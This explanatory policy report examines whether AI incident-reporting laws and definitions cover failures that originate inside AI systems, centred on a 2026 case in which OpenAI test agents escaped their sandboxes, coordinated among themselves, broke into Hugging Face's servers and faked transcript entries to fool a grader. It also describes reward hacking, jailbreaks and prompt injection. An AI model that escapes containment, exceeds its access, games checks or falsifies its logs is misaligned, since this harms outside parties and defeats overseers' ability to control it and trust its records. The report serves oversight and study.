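# Do AI oversight mandates cover failures that start inside AI systems, as well as misuse?

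## What separates a failure inside an AI system from misuse or attack?

AI oversight consists of the laws, regulators and government institutes that states use to limit artificial intelligence (AI) and respond when it does harm. Which authority may respond, and how, often depends on where the harm began. Someone may have used an AI system to commit a crime, an intruder may have tampered with the system or stolen it, or the system may have done something that nobody wanted or asked for. In 2026 several developers had to explain the conduct of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or filling in web forms. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but instead submitted visa applications on the live State Department website.

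### Three origins of harm

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. In an attack, an outsider manipulates the system, breaks into it or steals it. A system-originated failure is a harmful or out-of-scope action or output that neither an attacker nor the system's operator (the person or organisation running it) directed.

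Classifications differ on whether to separate misuse from malfunction. At a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, used three categories much like those above: security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, in which somebody intends the harm; and accidents and malfunctions, in which nobody does. At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories: attacks, in which AI is the object, and misuse and malfunction combined, in which AI is the subject. The second category thus covers both a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon and a chatbot that invents facts.

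Pairing misuse with malfunction makes some sense, since neither case involves a breach of the system's security. But the pairing doesn't help an investigator much, because there is a culprit to find in the bioweapon case and only a faulty model to examine in the chatbot case. NIST may still keep it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering revised incident guidance with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that stray from their task during training and evaluation.

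Failures that start inside an AI system range widely. At the ordinary end, a program that reads X-rays misses a fracture. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that scores well in training or testing without doing what its designers wanted. Training can also teach the wrong lesson. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. At the far end of the range, an agent pursues a goal its operator approved, but uses means the operator did not approve. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. The agent has a valid account and a working tool, but its permission to use the tool does not cover every use.

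The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both unreliable outputs and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system, as malfunctions. It is hard to say where along this range a malfunction becomes something more serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's), separates mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. A regulator would struggle to apply that test, because logs are much weaker evidence of what an agent "knew" than of what it did.

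Google DeepMind's scheme also includes structural risks, which fit none of the three origins. These are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's controls would have prevented.

### Inside the system and inside the company

A failure that starts inside an AI system can happen outside the company that built it, such as when a hospital's diagnostic program misreads a scan. An employee who uses an unreleased model to commit fraud is misusing it inside the company. A law may cover either kind of harm in one place and miss it in another.

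A model is publicly released when its developer makes it available to customers or to everyone. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal use as making a system available only within the developer's own organisation, where it does real work. They distinguish this from development, when the system exists but is not yet operational. In testing, the developer or an outside evaluator runs the model on set tasks to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold.

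AI developers often use different models internally from the ones they sell. Kwon and Casper note that developers use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Outsiders also see less of internal models, which don't attract the user complaints, academic study and press coverage that released models do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the damage a loss of control could do depends on the importance of the systems the AI is connected to, the resources it can reach and the actions its permissions allow. An AI on a developer's own network can have access to important systems, large resources and broad permissions.

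In practice, the settings overlap. A company may come to rely on an experimental model without deciding at any one point to deploy it. A model that writes code for its successor is doing both operational and development work. Tests can also have effects outside the test, as with the visa applications, which came from a test run.

### The definitions of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US government published a definition of failures that start in an agent. NIST issued it jointly with two security bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

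On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as far as the law permits. The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for now (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, it changes the terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law. The word "super" therefore does not imply that a system is especially capable.

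The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards must serve either to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. They may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can breach a limit that nobody wrote down. The incident may occur during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The agencies do not quantify "significant" and list severity scores as an area for future work.

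A footnote compares a control incident with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines, in short, as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies or the law. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted. But a control incident can happen without any intrusion. The agencies' examples include agents that manipulate physical machinery, contact outside parties or carry out financial transactions without authorisation.

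An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injections and backdoors, even though the agent visibly misbehaves. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email or on a web page so that an AI system will read it and treat it as an instruction. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a model to trigger later. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident.

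The exclusion follows from classifying incidents by their source. An injected command comes from a hostile person, so responders need to find out how that person got in and look for other victims. When there is no such person, they need to find out why the model took the action and why its containment failed. The two investigations may start from the same damage. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts the exclusion among the blind spots created by a focus on the laboratories, which matter to organisations that could become victims.

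Some cases remain hard to classify. In a laboratory study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The researchers had not specified the means, so whether the sabotage was uninstructed depends on how one interprets "at all costs". The definition also does not settle how to classify cases where an agent acts on a message from another agent, which is neither its operator nor obviously an adversary.

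An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose an engineer discovers that a test network was open to the internet for a week while agents worked in it. None of them used the opening, but the next agent might exploit the same weakness. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk fields build near-miss tracking into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

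### Five invented cases

The table applies the three origins and the October definition to five imaginary events.

| Event | Origin | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: a user hides a request for malicious software in a role-play story, and a public chatbot writes the code | Misuse | No. The user directed the output |
| Prompt injection: a fraudster's email contains hidden text, and a company's email agent forwards invoices to him | Attack on the system | No. An adversary directed the action |
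| Stolen weights: intruders copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from a developer's server | Attack on the system | No. The model is the target and takes no action |
| Faulty medical output: a hospital program labels a scan with a visible tumour as clear | System-originated failure | No. The program gave a wrong answer within its task |
| Escape from a test: an agent with a puzzle to solve in a closed network finds a faulty gateway and searches an outside company's server for the answer | System-originated failure | Yes, and a cybersecurity incident for the outside company |

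The medical case shows that system-originated failures include much more than control incidents. A health regulator may have full authority over the misread scan even though no agent evaded any control.

Other rows can fit more than one category. McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, so a user who gets a provider's hosted model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve has caused a security incident. On that view, the jailbreak is both misuse and a security incident. The theft of the weights is an attack, followed by misuse once the thieves use the model. If an agent had copied the weights out unprompted, the same loss would be a control incident. And if the email agent had deleted its logs without being told to after forwarding the invoices, an adversary would be behind the forwarding but not the deletion.

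Human error makes the escape harder to classify. Somebody misconfigured the gateway, and the developer may prefer to call the event an operational mistake by its staff. That description wouldn't exclude the escape from the agencies' definition, which expressly includes agents that exploit a weakness introduced by human error. Counting incidents is even harder. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and any agent that repeats an unwanted action across several runs would raise that question.

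### What a mandate consists of

A mandate is what a law or government decision charges a body to oversee, and the powers the body has to do so. Kwon and Casper write that a regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. A finer division into six parts is more useful for comparing authorities.

- Subject matter is the kind of system, activity or harm in the body's charge. A medical regulator's remit may include the diagnostic program and exclude the escaped agent.
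- Covered actors are those who bear duties. A rule for developers of the largest models may not bind the outside evaluator in whose test an agent escapes.
- The trigger is the event that sets a duty in motion. Sidhu and colleagues show how much turns on its wording: the EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, while California's also includes certain cases in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, before anyone is hurt.
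- A duty to report fixes who must tell which authority, and by when. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such formal notification from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.
- A power to investigate lets the body demand logs, question staff, inspect premises or test the model for itself.
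- A power to stop lets it halt a training run, suspend internal use or take a product off the market. A body that can only impose a fine afterwards lacks it.

A strong power in one part of an oversight mandate can be useless if another part is missing. Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in the oversight of internal use: an authority needs facts about a model's computing power, abilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but it often cannot compel disclosure of those facts until it has established jurisdiction. An authority with the right to demand a developer's code and model weights may never use that right because it does not know that the system exists.

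## How were the failures of 2026 discovered, and who was told?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its servers. It did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the agents were its own and that it had been testing them when they broke in. The public record of this failure is unusually full because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published accounts.

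### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a target program with a specified weakness. To prove that it has broken in, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the target protects. Agents were told to use only the specified weakness and that they would fail if they took another route, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

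The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI said in its 26 August technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget could keep working for days after running out of legitimate approaches.

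The agents in the attack ran on two models. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. The other 5% or so ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### The attack

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. On 8 July, some of them began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

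Agents also exploited a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one server process to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

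The damage to Hugging Face's customers was much smaller than that access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which records about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the same timeline. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the cybersecurity tests they were trying to pass. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

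OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the models broke in to obtain the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts (the logs of their reasoning and actions) and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They then spent days looking for ways to fool this grader and attacked Hugging Face for clues about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks.

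The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the group. A loose hierarchy also formed on the message board, where one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. No person at OpenAI directed the attack, but many of the agents were following another agent's instructions. The October definition of a control incident leaves unclear whether such a case counts.

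### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

In May, agents in training runs were already leaving one another messages on the package server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain in its report what the team did in response. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used six exposed Hugging Face credentials, and one agent set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack.

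A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers 14 days later.

The agents' traffic then overloaded the package server, which went down late on 4 July. When staff investigated on 5 July, they found signs of a full takeover. They took it offline, removed the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

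OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has published a check of this estimate. An alert might not have prevented the breach, since on 27 June people investigated one and let the test continue. Under a newer OpenAI rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

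### How the two companies connected the cases

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they had entered its production servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs during the company's investigation, because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. It reconstructed the events but could not identify the model behind them. It guessed that somebody had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model without restrictions. The company had mistaken a system-originated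 failure for misuse, which was reasonable because the two would have looked the same in the evidence on its servers.

On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate a different incident, in which agents in a new round of tests had broken into parts of its own research infrastructure, partly by using access that earlier agents had left behind. During that investigation, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. The companies realised that they were looking at the same event.

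OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July that its security team discovered the activity internally. The technical report suggests that this gives OpenAI too much credit. The team discovered an attack on OpenAI, and the link to Hugging Face emerged only when the two companies compared notes. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert of 19 July would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have traced the server name back to OpenAI, but OpenAI would then have learned of its own model's conduct from the company that the model had attacked.

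Shutting down the models took longer than finding them. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

### Notice to victims and governments

The table separates the July attack from the events around it. The delays in brackets run from the start of each event.

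| Event | Discovery | Discoverer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a government | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's training runs, by 26 May | Around 26 May | An OpenAI research or security team | None reported | None reported | No notice to classify |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, 26 June | Alert on 27 June (1 day); takeover recognised on 5 July (9 days) | OpenAI | OpenAI tells the software's maker, JFrog, of the flaw on 6 July (10 days) | None reported | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
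| Agents use an account on an unnamed storage service, from 9 July | By 20 July (11 days) | OpenAI | OpenAI says it notifies service owners directly; date not published | None reported | No duty cited |
| Agents take over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, 9 July | By 13 July (4 days) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face contacts Modal on 13 July (4 days) | None reported | No duty cited |
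| Agents enter Hugging Face's production servers, 11 July | By 13 July (2 days) | Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face on 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face tells law enforcement by 16 July (at most 5 days); OpenAI contacts authorities, date not published | No duty cited |
| Agents break into OpenAI's research infrastructure, 19 July | 19 July (same day) | OpenAI | OpenAI is the affected party | None reported | No notice to classify |

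Hugging Face, the victim, made the first known report to any authority, believing it was reporting a crime by an unknown attacker. Law enforcement had the complaint several days before anyone could have told it that the intruder was a model under test. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Schneier, a security writer, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the main US anti-hacking law.

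An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The remark, as KQED reports it, includes no date and does not name the authorities. The technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood, but none with a government. Its plans for future incidents assign responsibility for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" and do not mention regulators.

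It is therefore impossible to calculate how long OpenAI took to inform a government. KQED reports that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to give notice, but it is not certain that the notice was voluntary. The longest measurable gap is about eight weeks. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, and the public learned on 20 or 21 July that the company's agents could escape their test environment.

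Some owners of the systems the agents used found out only because others told them. Modal heard from Hugging Face, another victim, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI says agents entered four accounts on four outside services as part of the July attack, and "a few" more in other tests. It does not say when it told the accounts' owners.

### Findings and limits of the investigations

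OpenAI traces the failure to training. Its researchers reviewed the records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such rewards made similar behaviour more likely later. Agents also learned to probe their surroundings when the tools they expected were missing, and to pass messages through channels that nobody had set up for that purpose.

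The behaviour was visible in training records in the spring, although OpenAI only searched for it systematically after July. This is the report's most useful finding for an authority that might have wanted to act before the attack. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not have covered the behaviour, because OpenAI never intended to release this model.

The outside investigators focused on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and they spent six days at its offices. They found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader, not people.

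OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI handed over, unless the company means a different set of logs. A regulator investigating a similar incident would depend on the developer's logs, and in this case the agents under investigation had falsified some of the records.

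Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models, which they value at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors, found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

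Several questions were outside the agreed scope:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

OpenAI's report covers parts of the third and fourth questions, but the investigators neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every important coordinator of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. The attack may have wound down when it did partly by accident.

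### Other cases, and what the record leaves out

Other disclosures from 2026 have a similar setting. On 20 July, a day before its statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED also describes a test in April in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of a closed system and send a message. The model did so, then built itself a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, so only building that route counts as a system-originated failure. The unwanted visa applications also came from a test.

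Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, who refer to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

In late July, KQED could find only two developers of the most advanced models, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures. That doesn't show their models were worse than others', because a developer that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look more accident-prone than one that does neither. The July attack became public because it hit an outside company with good monitoring. Had the agents stayed within OpenAI's network, the public might have learned what they did only if OpenAI had chosen to publish it.

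None of these cases shows a released agent failing while a customer was using it. The closest example is GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the July incident, when its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's production servers and one copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The model was on sale at the time, but these agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its products.

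The effect of those protections is uncertain. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym. The instructions and software used in its products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and it ran them on its own models. They suggest that the July agents are a poor guide to how often the same model misbehaves in ordinary use, but they do not establish that rate. Calculating it would require counting customers' agents and the failures among them. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many incidents if customers run far more agents than OpenAI does in a test.

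## Do US state laws require developers to report such failures?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only one of the three US state laws on reporting failures of advanced AI was in force, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). An official at the state office that receives the reports said the attack fell below the law's threshold. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect later and, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), use the same definition of a reportable incident. If the official is right, a developer would not have to report a repeat of the attack in 2028 to any of the three states.

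### Who must publish and report, and by when

The laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed that figure today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train such a model, even if it never sells the model. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

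California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but the state does not set the standards. The law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Any frontier developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. This requirement applies only when a developer makes a model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that ran most of the July agents, so it did not have to publish a transparency report for it. The duty to report incidents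 also covers unreleased models.

The table compares the incident rules. The New York details come from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, and the Illinois details from the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
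| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

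California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In such cases, California requires the developer to notify an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline start at different moments, so New York's may be less strict than it looks. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that SB 53 does not define "discover". New York's starts when a developer has "made or reached the determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", according to Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces.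 If the law works as the memo describes, a company that spends 30 days deciding whether an event qualifies could report it on day 33 and still be on time.

A report under SB 53 can be brief. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Developers have to report only incidents that involve their own frontier models. Outside evaluators don't have to report a model that escapes during their tests, and neither do victims such as Hugging Face. Members of the public may file reports in California. The state's emergency office can choose whether to review these, but it must review every report from a developer.

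Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to report. For any company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

All three laws are recent, and New York rewrote its law before it took effect. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that lawmakers took up in January 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the 2025 text, so descriptions of the original bill are out of date. The law exempts universities doing academic research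 on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

The legal database Counsel Stack has the original text of California's reporting rules. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws the state has also passed on independent auditors. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

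Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the day before OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. None of the three legislatures could have had that attack in mind when it chose the definition.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena note that three of them require actual harm.

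| Trigger | Source of the conduct | Harm that must occur first |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or removal of them | Usually an outsider, though an employee or an agent could also do it | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A person misusing the model, or the model itself | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
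| Loss of control of a frontier model | The model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception: a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The model | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The definition of catastrophic risk also covers both misuse and failures that start inside the system. It includes three kinds of conduct by a frontier model that could contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which normally involves a person who wants the weapon. The second is committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The third is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

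The findings at the start of SB 53 name catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give loss of control as an example. The law can still be criticised because it usually requires someone to be hurt before a developer must report a failure that starts inside a model.

The drafting history supports this criticism. Late amendments to the bill added the "death or bodily injury" condition to the reporting triggers for model weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Without that condition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the July attack was not reportable, because its agents had left their test environment, taken over an internal server and spent two days in another company's systems. OpenAI could still have argued this, because SB 53 does not define "loss of control".

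Even if a state lowered the required level of catastrophic risk, developers would still not have to report some of these failures. The deception trigger requires no injury, but it applies only if the model deceives its own developer. The loss-of-control trigger applies only if someone is hurt. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, but nobody is injured and its developer's monitoring records every step. The agent has not deceived its developer or hurt anyone, so neither trigger would require the developer to report the break-in.

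The definition also excludes near misses, unless they involve deception that meets the test. It excludes ordinary errors too, such as a misread scan. A medical regulator may already cover misread scans, and few diagnostic programs are likely to be frontier models.

There are reasons to define reportable incidents narrowly. An agency that received hundreds of trivial reports might overlook a serious one, and developers might monitor their models less closely if the law required them to report every problem they found. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

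Arnold and Llerena accept that badly designed reporting rules can discourage careful risk assessment. But they argue that broad definitions can work for short reports, while narrow categories suit more burdensome disclosures. They also point out that a rule limited to mass casualties and enormous damage gives a government little information it would not get anyway. Their argument is persuasive for an event as serious as the July attack, since a short notice would have taken OpenAI very little work compared with the investigation it was already conducting.

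### The July attack and the deception trigger

Nobody was injured in the July attack, and its known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could apply. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

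Arnold and Llerena analyzed these elements in July, soon after OpenAI's first statement, and found each one uncertain. The detailed reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on 26 August change the analysis of deception in particular.

The investigators found that some of the agents had faked entries in their own transcripts to hide what they were doing. In July, before this was known, it was possible to argue that the agents had simply used every available means to complete their task. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

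OpenAI could still dispute that this was deception "against the frontier developer". The fakes were small experiments meant to fool an automated grader that did not exist, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect its monitoring logs. These objections are weak if the law covers attempts, because a grader would have been part of OpenAI's own monitoring. The phrase "to subvert" can describe what the agents tried to do as well as what they achieved, but OpenAI's position would be much stronger if a court required successful deception.

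The other misconduct fits this element less well. The agents defeated one of OpenAI's controls when they exploited a software flaw to leave the sandbox, but exploiting a flaw is not clearly a deceptive technique. Using stolen credentials was deceptive, but it deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. The case that this element is met therefore rests mainly on the faked transcripts, a minor part of the attack.

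SB 53 excludes safety evaluations only from its deception trigger, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. If a model caused a death through loss of control during a test, the developer would still have to report it. Two news outlets described the exclusion more broadly. KQED reported in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

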